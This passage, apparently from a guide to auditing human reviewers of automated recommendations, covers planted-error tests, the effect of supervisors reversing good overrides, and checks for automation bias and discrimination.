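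The audit should record what reviewers decide and also what happens next. Imagine that supervisors have to confirm each override, and that the results look like this:

| | Reviewers' decisions | After supervisors' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors overruled | 30 of 40 (75%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Right recommendations overruled | 12 of 360 (3.3%) | 10 of 360 (2.8%) |

By the arithmetic used earlier, which treats all mistakes as equally serious, these reviewers improve on the system if it is wrong more than about 4.3% of the time. Once supervisors have reversed a third of the good overrides, that threshold rises to about 5.3%. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewers' decisions would cut the error rate to about 4.4%, but the supervisors' reversals would raise it to about 5.1%. The organisation would be paying for two layers of review and getting slightly worse decisions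 than the system would make alone.

The system's normal error rate has to be estimated from a random sample of its real recommendations, because the organisation chose to make 10% of those in the audit wrong. This many errors could also make reviewers unusually alert, so spreading them over several months would be more realistic. Forty errors is about the minimum for a useful estimate of the detection rate. Even then, catching 30 of them is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 86%.

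The time reviewers spend on each case helps to interpret the results. If a file takes five minutes to read and reviewers typically spend 40 seconds on it, they can't be reading all of it. If they still catch most of the planted errors, the errors were probably too obvious.

The organisation can find out why reviewers missed errors by giving the same cases to similar staff without the recommendation. If these staff also get the cases wrong, reviewers need better information or more expertise. If they get them right, as many people did with the meals, the recommendation is probably misleading the reviewers, and the organisation could try making them decide before they see it. It should also ask reviewers, without threat of punishment, whether they had doubts about the errors they accepted. Someone who noticed an error but let it through may fear the consequences of overruling, and changing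 the interface won't remove that fear.

The organisation should also compare the results for different groups of people, to check for discrimination.

Some decisions have no right answer, such as which of two defensible methods an analyst should use, so an organisation cannot test reviewers by planting errors. It can instead randomise which option the system recommends, as Anthropic did in its trial with analysts. If reviewers nearly always choose whichever option the system recommends, the system is making the choice.
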